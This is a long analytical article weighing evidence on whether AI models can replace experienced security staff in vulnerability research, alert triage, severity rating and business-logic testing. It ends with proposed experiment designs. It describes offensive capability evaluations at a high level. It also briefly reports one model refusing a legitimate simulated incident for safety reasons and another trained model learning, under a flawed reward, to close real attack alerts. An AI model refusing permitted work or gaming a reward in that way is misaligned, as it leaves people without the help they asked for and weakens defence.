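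The team then tested whether ARTEMIS could have found four of the flaws it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints, ranging from detailed ones to only the machine's name, and it found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill to exploit a flaw but struggled to spot where one might be. Van der Baan credits his tester with being able to spot this when she kept returning to the checkout. The experiment therefore gives some support to people who value experience, but it covered only four flaws, and the models are now more than a year old. Lin and colleagues also expect many of the problems with graphical interfaces to disappear as models get better at controlling computers through a screen.

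### Reports to real software projects

Maintainers of software projects receive reports of the flaws that models find, so they see the results without having designed a test. Nicholas Carlini used a model to find flaws in such projects in two passes. In the first, a short script starts a separate run of the model for each source file, asking it to find an exploitable flaw and to begin with that file, which spreads the search across the program. In the second, a new set of runs takes the resulting reports one at a time and tries to confirm that each flaw is exploitable. Ptacek writes that almost everything that survives the second pass is right.

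The second pass is a small amount of triage that removes false reports. Without it, a maintainer has to discard them, which can take longer than the model took to produce them. A model can do this triage well because it can often test whether an attack works.

Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle messages to the Linux kernel's security list, wrote in 2026 that the list used to receive two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless ones generated by AI. From the start of 2026 it rose again, to between five and ten a day, but most of the reports were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. People using different tools also began to report the same flaws.

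Tarreau gave his impression and had not published a count. But he has no model to sell, and he had seen both the false reports and the correct ones. His account doesn't explain the change. People may have had better models, or may have started checking their findings before sending them, as Carlini does. Most of the reports were correct, but that doesn't mean most of the flaws were serious.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in early 2026. A few months later it announced fixes for 271 that it had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla said it had seen no category of flaw that people could find but the model could not, and no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. This supports Ptacek's forecast about ordinary vulnerability research, but not a claim that models already surpass the best people.

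Mythos Preview produced a less impressive result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report listing five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, which it considered low in severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

These results are compatible. Firefox is much larger than curl and runs code from any website a user visits, so it has many more places for flaws. Other AI tools had also searched curl already, and its developers had fixed many bugs they found. The model may have found little because there was little left, or it may have missed flaws that a person would have caught. Nobody can tell which until someone finds another flaw. The four rejected findings are easier to interpret, because they show that a strong model could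 still call a vulnerability confirmed when the people who knew the program disagreed.

### Separating scale from training and tools

AISI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as finished products. The newer product may have more parameters, better data, more practice on scored tasks or all of these, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Those improvements could come from any mixture of causes.

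AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, versions saved at different points in its development. The newer one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the older one, and was the first to finish Cooling Tower. The difference on The Last Ones could be chance, but together the results suggest that further training can matter even without a new model. In the RSAC quiz, the model with the most wrong answers was llama-7b, an early model with seven billion parameters. It did worse than much smaller models, including two with half a billion parameters, so its size evidently did not make up for older data or training methods.

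The effect of tools is clearest in the ARTEMIS study. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. Each score came from a single run, but the gap between the highest and lowest is larger than a small change could plausibly produce. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, however, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but helps a model plan and keep track of its work on a large network. A test that uses a simple scaffold may therefore miss much of what a model could do in a real organisation, and results from an excellent scaffold partly reflect the skill of the people who built it. Mozilla similarly credited the increase at Firefox both to better models and to its own better techniques for directing them and filtering their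 output.

### Many attempts or good choices

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses during the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit. A model may therefore score low only because it ran out of tokens, or high because it was given enough for a long and expensive search.

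How much repeated attempts help on a task with a clear test depends on how often each one succeeds. If each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Someone who sees only a success might think the model was skilled.

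McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such gains depend on having a test, though not on security tasks. They let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The extra submissions raised scores by about 25 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by about nine points when they did not. In AISI's security tests, models always received confirmation when they succeeded, so there is no such comparison for security. Triage is closer to the condition without feedback, because dismissed alerts rarely bring any.

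Extra attempts don't explain all of the progress, though. In the same analysis, newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks than older ones, especially the harder tasks, and solved them more consistently and with fewer tokens. Besides being able to try for longer, the models have evidently become better at choosing what to try, or at carrying it out. This improvement may or may not come from making the models larger.

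The number of attempts would matter more if failures had consequences. Suppose every action an attacker takes has a 1 per cent chance of alerting a defender. An expert who needs 20 actions goes unnoticed with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. A model that needs 200 actions for the same result goes unnoticed only about 13 per cent of the time. The two would get the same score on The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Even the test on the university network did not fully measure this risk of detection, because the IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

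Searching source code carries no such risk, because a model can read the same file a thousand times without alerting anyone. A flaw it finds on the last attempt can be just as real as one an expert would have noticed at once. A long, badly directed search therefore uses only computing power, as long as the real flaws can be separated from the false ones without taking up a maintainer's time.

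## Evidence from triage, severity and business logic

If the argument from experience is right, models should do worst where the right answer depends on the setting: whether an alert matters to a particular company, how much harm a flaw could do there, and what the company's software is supposed to forbid. Researchers have measured these decisions less often than attacks, partly because few of them have a known correct answer. Companies that sell security testing or AI tools have published surveys and accounts of their own work, but these are weaker evidence than controlled tests.

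### Alerts and malware

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the security software company CrowdStrike, tested models in *CyberSOCEval* on two jobs that analysts in security operations centres mostly do by hand: analysing malware and interpreting reports on attackers and their methods. The malware part has 609 multiple-choice questions about logs from malicious programs that the team ran in a sandbox, an isolated system that records everything a program does. The other part has 588 questions about 45 reports. Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked every one. A question could have several right answers, and a model scored only if it chose all of them and no others.

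Models got 23 to 34 per cent of the malware questions right. On the threat reports they got 43 to 53 per cent when they saw the pages as images, and five to ten points more when they received the text. Random guessing would have scored 0.63 and 1.7 per cent. The strict marking makes the scores look worse than they are. If a model judges each option correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets a question with $m$ options fully right with probability $q^m$. For $q = 0.9$,

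$$0.9^{6} \approx 0.53 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

which are close to the best scores on the two halves, where questions had up to six and up to ten options. Many questions had fewer, so the models were probably less accurate than this on each option. But a score of 34 per cent is compatible with being right about most of the individual statements. It also doesn't place models below analysts, because the baseline was random guessing.

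Deason and colleagues found that larger, more recent models tended to do better, and took this as confirmation that scaling works. Recent models also have newer data and better training, so the trend is weak evidence about size alone. More surprisingly, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had a much smaller advantage over other models than they do in mathematics and coding. The team suggests that developers had not trained them to reason about security analysis. If so, skill at tasks with checkable answers in other fields had not carried over to security on its own. Alternatively, the task may depend on whether the model recognises a clue in the log, in which case thinking for longer would add little.

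Those models are now old, and the few newer results are hard to compare with them. *CT0* (2026) reports 142 right answers to 478 of the malware questions, or 29.7 per cent, but with a short limit on answer length. Letting the model think for longer evidently helped somewhat, and was the only method in the paper's experiments that beat short answers.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 76.3 per cent of the malware tasks, and 82.1 per cent when one added sentence explained how its clean-up of the malware would be graded. So some of the failures came from missing information about the grading, which a new analyst would get by asking. In incident response, the two overall scores in *SecRespond* (2026) rose from 69.5 to 79.0 and from 56.4 to 65.7 between Claude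 Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7's average leaves out one of the ten simulated incidents, which the model refused to work on for safety reasons.

SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that multiple-choice tests omit the hardest part of the job. Someone else has chosen the question, as in the RSAC quiz, and has also collected the evidence, so the model never has to decide what to look at, when to ask for more data or when to pass the case to a colleague. Ignoring an important signal has no real consequences, and "I don't know, let me check" is never a valid answer. SentinelOne sells security products, but its criticism of the format is fair. Deason and colleagues themselves warn against treating their scores as a prediction of performance in a real organisation. They would like to test triage in a business context, but say that the correct priorities are subjective and realistic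 context is hard to supply.

SentinelOne is less careful elsewhere. Its summary says that every benchmark it reviewed uses language models to evaluate language models, but CyberSOCEval used them only to help write the questions and marked the answers against a fixed key. The malware scores SentinelOne quotes, from the teens to the high 20s, also appear to date from before Deason and colleagues fixed a bug in their code.

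Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench is closer to a real investigation. An agent must investigate eight attacks by querying 57 tables of logs that cover 44 days, and it earns partial credit for useful steps. The best model scored 0.368 out of 1, and the average was 0.249, which suggests that the models of the time were poor at planning an investigation. But the test uses a single fictional company with tidy records, so it leaves out much of what analysts have to learn about their own network.

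Deason and colleagues cite an earlier direct test of alert triage, a 2024 thesis by Oniagbi. It found that, in an artificial laboratory, a model sped up analysts' first look at alerts but worked best as their assistant. A later paper reports that the model was 91.4 per cent accurate at sorting events into interesting and uninteresting. This figure means little without the share of events that were interesting, because if only 5 per cent were, a program that labelled every event uninteresting would have been 95 per cent accurate.

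### Rating severity

People who receive reports from models now complain more about real flaws with the wrong rating than about invented ones. Josh Aas (2026) of the Internet Security Research Group, which promotes safer programming languages, writes that a model's report in 2025 was quite likely to be worthless. By July 2026, he writes, a report probably described a real bug, but models still commonly got its severity or exploitability wrong. This is an informed impression, and Aas gives no counts. Despite this criticism, he doubts that human testers would be more effective than models at reducing the number of flaws in a program.

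Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. Trail of Bits, which sells expert security reviews, joined OpenAI in June 2026 in a programme called Patch the Planet, in which its engineers use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The company reports that general tools for removing false positives are of limited help. Documentation specific to each project, such as an account of which attackers the project tries to resist and how it defines severity, helped most. Trail of Bits calls one cryptography project's security documentation "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives, but publishes no before-and-after rates.

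This suggests that much of the overrating comes from missing context. A model that doesn't know how people use a program has some reason to assume the worst, as NVD staff do when a flaw comes without details. But documentation might also help by telling the model which rating people want, without improving its understanding of the danger. Comparing the ratings with later attacks could distinguish these explanations, but nobody in the programme has published such a comparison.

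OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that engineers manually reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, checked it against the project's documents, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI admits that its models produce many false positives, and this is more credible because OpenAI sells the models. But the commercial interests are mixed. Trail of Bits benefits if people believe that models need expert supervision. HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside testers, says in its own *Patch the Planet* that it provides the system for receiving and triaging the reports.

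Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* page lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, with 472 repairs accepted so far. These figures show that models and engineers are productive together, but not how much the engineers' judgement contributed, because the tally leaves out the findings they rejected and the ratings they changed. The page also includes praise from maintainers, one of whom says that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". That matches Aas's impression, but Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish.

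The engineers also credit the model with some judgement. They gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the narrow goal of finding flaws that a remote attacker could exploit in a heavily reviewed program, but did not tell it how. The model decided that reading the source code would be a poor use of time and built a set of fuzzing tests in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would take one of its specialists two or three weeks, and says the model made good choices about what to test and which findings not to report. In this task the model could run the program to see which inputs broke it, but such a test would not show what a project's maintainers regard as critical.

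Older measured evidence on severity comes from CTIBench, a set of tests from Rochester Institute of Technology in which models infer CVSS ratings from descriptions of flaws. SentinelOne reports that the models' errors were systematic as well as random, so combining many answers would not remove them all. But the official ratings are an uncertain standard, because human raters often disagree with them and with their own earlier answers.

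### Cases newer than the training data

The written record may itself mislead models. For *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues gave three models 384 published flaws, half from before the models' training data ended and half from after. They asked the models the four questions in CISA's decision tree: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing.

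The models' average F1 score was higher on the newer flaws (0.44) than on the older ones (0.39), even though they might have read about the older ones in training. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that information about a flaw changes as people develop attacks and repairs, so the training data may contain outdated and conflicting accounts. For a new flaw, a model has only the current description. If this explanation is right, training on more text of the same kind could make some judgements worse.

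The evidence for the explanation is weak. The team did not examine the training data, which the developers keep secret, and the difference was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level ($p = 0.075$). Even that calculation treats 144 combinations of model, question and prompting method as independent, although they reuse the same models and flaws. The newer flaws may also have been easier. All three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5) were cheap, and their developers have long since replaced them.

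The fourth question is more relevant to the argument from experience, because its answer depends on the organisation. CISA's data contains no answers to it, so the researchers invented three organisations with high, medium and low stakes, and described one in each prompt. Gemini's best score was about 0.47, and the other two models never exceeded 0.28. Guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33. So these models did badly even with a description of the setting.

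But the answer key assigned each organisation a single level, whatever the flaw. A model told it was protecting a power plant lost marks for deciding that a minor bug in a blogging tool posed little danger to the plant. An expert might have made the same decision, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect bad judgement.

### Whether a flaw affects a particular project

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of setting. Most programs use components that other people wrote, and automatic scanners raise an alert whenever one of them has a known flaw, though often the program never runs the faulty part. The researchers, from Purdue University and the software company Red Hat, collected 75 such alerts from 35 real projects. Each agent received a project's full source code and the flaw's catalogue number, looked up the rest itself, and had ten minutes to decide whether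 the flaw affected the project. If the agent decided it did not, it had to choose one of several standard reasons, adapted from the US government's list for VEX.

Five people with experience in software and security made the answer key, taking about half an hour per case. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed only moderately on 15 practice cases (a coefficient of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement). The flaw affected the project in 22 of the 75 cases, so always answering "not affected" would be right 70.7 per cent of the time.

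| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of affected projects it caught (%) | Share of its warnings that were right (%) | Right answer and reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 88.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Trivy, a conventional scanner | 38.7 | 59.1 | 26.0 | – |
| OSV-Scanner, a conventional scanner | 33.3 | 77.3 | 27.4 | – |

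The models were far better than the scanners, so they were evidently using what they found in the project. They were less reliable at identifying the reason, which matters because different reasons call for different follow-up. Some of these errors were debatable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 had named a configuration setting as the reason instead of code that never runs, and found both explanations valid in four.

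The two best models had almost the same accuracy but made different mistakes. On average, GPT-5.5 missed 6 of the 22 affected projects and raised 2 false warnings, while Opus 4.6 missed 2.7 and raised 6. If a missed project costs $C$ times as much as an unnecessary repair, the total cost of their mistakes is

$$6C + 2 \quad\text{for GPT-5.5 and}\quad 2.7C + 6 \quad\text{for Opus 4.6.}$$

Opus 4.6 is therefore the better choice whenever $C$ is above about 1.2, which it usually would be. The exact threshold is uncertain because there are so few cases, but a small lead in accuracy does not make a model's judgement better for every organisation.

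These results count against a broad version of the argument from experience. Whether a flaw affects a project depends on the setting, and general-purpose models could usually determine whether it did when the relevant facts were in the files. But the test covers only a project's documented or default conditions. Shi and colleagues say that files cannot fully capture what users enter or how an organisation has configured the program. For the customer-name function, an agent could find a length check elsewhere in the code but could not tell whether the company's firewall still blocked outsiders.

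### Teaching a system one product

Splunk, which sells monitoring and security software, has tried supplying this kind of knowledge in writing. Outsiders send the company reports of possible flaws in its products in the hope of a reward. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Splunk engineer Gabriel Nitu describes giving a language model instructions that cover how the products work, which behaviour is intended, which past reports were false alarms, and how the team rates severity. The model then gathers evidence on each report and proposes a verdict.

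Some of the rules address the poor feedback that analysts get on alerts they dismiss. The system may not reject a report just because it found no flaw. To call a report a false positive, it must find positive proof in the code, documentation, configuration or running product. It may call a report a duplicate only if it has the same root cause as the earlier one. Two AI reviewers examine code independently, and if they still disagree after comparing findings, the system posts no verdict.

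Nitu says the system reached a proposed verdict up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which took two or three hours for a typical report. He does not give its accuracy, or compare the same model with and without the product knowledge, so he has not measured how much that knowledge helped. Asked whether the team could claim 99 per cent confidence, he replies that the number would mean nothing without a defined set of cases and known answers. Instead, he offers the weaker evidence that, over two months and hundreds of test runs, he corrected the instructions whenever a verdict was wrong, until the earlier kinds of mistake stopped appearing. This shows that the corrections worked on the errors he found, but not how often the system makes errors of a kind he hadn't seen.

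Nitu claims that nobody can buy product judgement by paying for a better model. A better model wouldn't know unpublished facts about Splunk's products, but his examples support the need for local knowledge more than the need for a human career. He says that a new security engineer couldn't do the work without the documentation either. The team learned some of its rules "the hard way", so part of what the model received came from human experience. Once somebody had written the rules down, the model could apply them without having lived through the cases. It is still an open question whether finding new rules requires people. At Splunk, people still do this by reviewing verdicts and updating the instructions, and nobody there has reported trying a system that updates its own.

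### Business logic flaws

Whether something is a business logic flaw depends on what the organisation intended, which the code may not show. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, Kara Sprague argues that this gives people an advantage. She says the code may not show why a refund needs approval or who should be allowed to authorise a payment. Someone therefore has to give the model this information, and she says knowing which details matter takes experience. HackerOne's business depends on outside testers, so it gains if customers think those testers are hard to replace.

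Sprague's main evidence is HackerOne's 2026 survey, in which 72 per cent of researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category of flaw. She rightly calls this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Researchers may be moving to these flaws because they are hard for models to find, or because rewards for simpler flaws have fallen now that so many people use AI to find them. In the same survey, 85 per cent said they were building their AI skills, so some of the growth probably comes from people and models working together.

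Her figures on reports are more useful for judging the burden of triage. Since January 2025, submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown by a factor of 2.8 and valid reports by a factor of 1.9. The valid share has therefore fallen to $1.9/2.8$, or about 68 per cent, of its earlier level, although some of the reports not counted as valid are still awaiting a decision. She can't say how much of either increase is due to AI.

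Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Discovery or Memorization?* using their benchmark AnonVul, which contains 132 real business logic flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. One comes from Graylog, a program for managing logs. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens, which let software act on a user's behalf, only for their own accounts. The program checked whether a user could create tokens but didn't check whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could create one for an administrator and gain the administrator's powers.

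Nothing crashes when this happens, and the server gives the same response as for a legitimate request. For each flaw, the researchers built a hidden checker that detects only the forbidden result, such as a user obtaining a working token for somebody else. They confirmed that an attack triggered the checker on the faulty version but not on the repaired one. They also changed names and other details that could identify the software, so that models couldn't just recall the published flaw. Each model had two attempts at every flaw, one with only the running application and one with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

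| Model | Running application only (%) | With source code (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6 | 21.2 | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 |

Together the models found 63 of the 132 flaws. If the flaws had all been equally difficult and the 12 attempts at each one independent, the models should have found a share of

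$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{12}(1 - p_i) \approx 0.86,$$

or about 113, where $p_i$ is the success rate of each combination of model and access. The shortfall means that some flaws were much harder for all the models, so running the same ones a few more times would probably help less than it does on many hacking challenges.

Yang and colleagues raised the limits to an hour and $50 per attempt for ten of the unsolved flaws. Only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded, and 5 of those stayed within the original limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been in the main test, did best, with 4 successes in 20 attempts. The providers' safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the test did not measure how well that model can find such flaws.

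The test doesn't show that people are better either, because the leaderboard includes no human testers working under the same limits. People had found all 132 flaws, perhaps with AI help, but we don't know how long they took or how many others had looked and missed them. The scores also count only the target flaw, so GPT-5.4 got no credit for reporting four other genuine defects in Gitea, a program for hosting code.

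Restoring the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws raised the models' success rate from 21.25 to 40.83 per cent. Yang and colleagues see this as a warning about memorisation, and some models did try to recall published flaws in the named product. But the models also recalled ordinary facts about how the software works, as a human expert would when testing a familiar product. Their success rate on new flaws in a named product would probably fall between the two figures. The lower figure is the better guide for a private online shop, such as the one in van der Baan's coupon story, because nobody has published anything about its code.

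The team read all 1,353 failed attempts and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Main problem | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not work out which action the rules should forbid | 35 |
| Could not carry a test through, for example by losing a needed login | 24 |
| Looked in the wrong place or made wrong assumptions about the interface | 22 |
| Misjudged the result | 14 |
| Saw the decisive evidence and did not use it | 5 |

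The argument from experience predicts the most common problem, which accounted for 59 per cent of failures by Opus 4.8, the best model. Better technical skill may have removed other obstacles and left this one. But Opus 4.8 could sometimes infer the rule. On Gitea, it worked out from the running application alone that a collaborator with read-only access should not be able to obtain an unpublished release.

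Many of the other failures have little to do with unwritten rules. MiniMax M2.5, like ARTEMIS on the university network, treated a server's success code as proof of success, although the page displayed a message that access was unauthorised. In another run, GLM 5.2 tried to test whether one user could delete another's passkey (a replacement for a password), but it first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, which left nothing to test. Practice with clear feedback could plausibly teach a model to avoid both mistakes.

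Practice on other programs is less certain to teach a model what a particular company meant to allow. Some rules are common, such as keeping one customer from reading another's orders, and a model can learn these from many examples. Other rules are specific to one company. A shop might let customers combine discounts during a sale but forbid it the rest of the year. A tester who is unsure can ask the shop's staff, but the models in AnonVul had only the application and, in half of their attempts, its source code.

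## Tests that would separate scale from experience

Suppose next year's best model finds twice as many of AnonVul's business logic flaws as Claude Opus 4.8 did. People who expect scale to be enough would credit the model's size, while those who think machines need their own experience would credit the extra practice its developers gave it. Those who think human experience is irreplaceable could reply that people had since written more about such flaws, or that the test never required experience. New models usually differ from old ones in several ways at once, so we couldn't tell from a higher score alone which explanation is right, and would need experiments that change one thing at a time.

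### What each view predicts

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that one developer trained at several sizes on the same data. They can test the effect of local knowledge by comparing the same model with and without an organisation's records, and the effect of practice by comparing a copy that has worked on the organisation's systems with one that has not.

| Change | If human experience is irreplaceable | If scale is enough | If machines need their own experience |
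|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same inputs | Scores level off below experts' | Scores keep rising towards experts' | Scores level off where text lacks what experts learned |
| Organisation's records supplied | Some gain, but experts with the same records stay ahead | Large models match experts with the same records | Some gain, but less where the records omit reasons |
| Practice on the organisation's systems | Little gain, especially on unfamiliar cases | Little gain beyond what a larger model would achieve anyway | The remaining gap closes |

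The case for scale does not require a model to guess local facts, only to match experts who have the same information.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a hospital has 600 reported flaws, and four groups judge whether an outsider could exploit each one in the hospital's own systems. The groups are a smaller model, a larger model from the same family, experts with long careers elsewhere, and experts who have worked at the hospital for years. For a random half of the flaws, every group also gets the hospital's records, such as network maps, configuration files and repair history. Another copy of the larger model gets the records and a month of practice on a test copy of the systems. Testers then try to exploit each flaw to find the right answers.

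Suppose the resident experts are right 85 per cent of the time, and the outside experts, without the records, are right 65 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the larger model scores 64 per cent without the records and 84 per cent with them. The table shows these results under "missing information", beside three other patterns the same experiment could produce.

| Score (%) | Missing information | Human experience | Scale alone | Practice on the system |
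|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no records | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Larger model, no records | 64 | 64 | 84 | 64 |
| Larger model, records | 84 | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Larger model, records and practice | 85 | 71 | 85 | 84 |
| Outside experts, no records | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Outside experts, records | 83 | 83 | 83 | 71 |
| Resident experts, records | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

In the "missing information" column, a larger model adds 4 points and the records add 20. The outside experts gain almost as much from the records, so both they and the model had mostly lacked facts about the hospital. Extra training on other text would not supply those facts. Human experience would still have value, because the staff may have needed years to learn which facts to record. The researchers would also have to remove the residents' earlier verdicts on these flaws, or the model could copy them.

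If human experience has value that the model cannot replace, the outside experts should make much better use of the same records than the model. In that column they reach 83 per cent while the model reaches 70, and a month of practice adds only one point. That result would show a weakness in one model, but the gap would have to persist through several generations of larger models with more practice to show that the advantage lasts.

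If a larger model scored 84 per cent without the records, scale alone would explain the result, but the researchers should first check for leaks, such as a published description of the hospital's network. If there are none, the code and reports must contain clues that the outside experts missed. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, so the experiment would need more models from the same family.

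In the last column, the model and the outside experts both reach only about 70 per cent with the records, and the model reaches 84 per cent after practice. In that case, the residents' advantage comes from something they learned by working on these systems, and the model can learn it too. To test whether that knowledge is local, another copy of the model should practise for just as long on a different hospital's systems. If it improves as much, the benefit is general skill.

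*SERA* (2026), a study of coding agents, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 synthetic examples of work on Django, a framework for building websites. On Django tasks, the model matched its larger teacher, which scored 51.2 per cent, and did much better than a version trained only on general examples. Practice on a particular codebase can therefore make up for size in programming, but the tasks did not require deciding which flaws were dangerous.

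### The nearest study in security

In security, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closest to the worked comparison, though without human judges. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure and had models decide which alerts to close. Earlier stages of the system had detected 53 per cent of the attacks. After a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed the alerts it classified as harmless, analysts still had an alert for 30 per cent of the attacks. Without the records that link people, devices and services, this fell to 21 per cent. With the records, the stronger Gemini 4 left analysts an alert for 37 per cent of the attacks.

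The records and the better model helped by similar amounts. But the difference between the two models was only about five attacks out of 73, and the models differ in more than size. The nine-point effect of the records was measured on the smaller model, so it doesn't show whether the records would help a better model less.

Canale also trained a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, on 1,208 alerts from ten simulated versions of the company. On types of attack it had seen in training, it wrongly closed 16 per cent of the alerts that showed an attack, compared with 45 per cent for flash-lite. Canale then repeated the training with ten types of attack left out. After learning from labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts for the missing types. Reinforcement learning raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43 and 86 per cent.

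The scoring may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ on average and sending it on earns $0.5p$, so closing pays better whenever

$$1 - 2p > 0.5p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.4.$$

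A model could thus learn to close an alert that it considered 39 per cent likely to be an attack. Canale presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, a badly chosen reward caused the harm, and the result is weak evidence about what machines can learn from practice. Either way, tests of practice need several training runs and unfamiliar attacks, because the same method would have looked successful on familiar attacks alone.

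### Controls

Every case should be newer than the training data of every model in the test. Al Haddad and colleagues' three models had different cutoff dates, so the team left out flaws published between the earliest and the latest. Researchers should also check what models with internet access looked up. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, reviewed every web address the agents opened to make sure none revealed a solution. Familiar software can also give a model an advantage, even if the flaw is new. A quarter of the projects in Wang and colleagues' test had already appeared in the practice set with different flaws, so researchers should report scores for such projects separately.

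The tests must be scored against what happened rather than the residents' opinions, and official labels have errors too. Al Haddad and colleagues found a 2019 flaw with no exploitation or working example listed in CISA's data, although a public archive held at least a demonstration of an attack. In triage, independent investigators would have to examine a random sample of dismissed alerts as thoroughly as the ones analysts escalated. For predicting attacks, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a research review, recommends a public benchmark with cases split by date and every flaw monitored for exploitation over the same period. Such a benchmark would still not show which flaws the hospital should repair first.

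Equal time matters because outsiders can be very slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code. On the few tasks both attempted, the contractors took roughly 5 to 19 times as long. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Models failed it in all 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models did but had trouble with the wider context. These were 2025 models on a handful of programming tasks, but the results show that a one-hour limit could make a slow outsider look incapable. Researchers should therefore report scores at several time limits.

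Equal information is harder to arrange, because the researchers can't erase what the residents remember. They could instead ask the residents to write down every fact they relied on, then give these notes to another copy of the model. If that copy's score rises to the residents' level, the model had lacked knowledge that the residents could state when asked.

Tests should score missed dangers and false alarms separately. In Canale's experiment, the two Gemini models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but also closed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tests models on security incidents, reports 97.1 per cent accuracy for GPT-5 on one set of 35 alerts. Only five of those alerts were real attacks, and GPT-5 identified four. With so few attacks, its true detection rate could be from about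 28 to 99 per cent.

The number of cases needed depends on the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each condition then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. To distinguish 64 from 84 per cent takes about 72, so the hospital's 300 flaws per condition are plenty for measuring the effect of the records. Distinguishing 80 from 85 per cent takes about 900. The experiment therefore could not establish that a model with 84 per cent had truly matched residents with 85.

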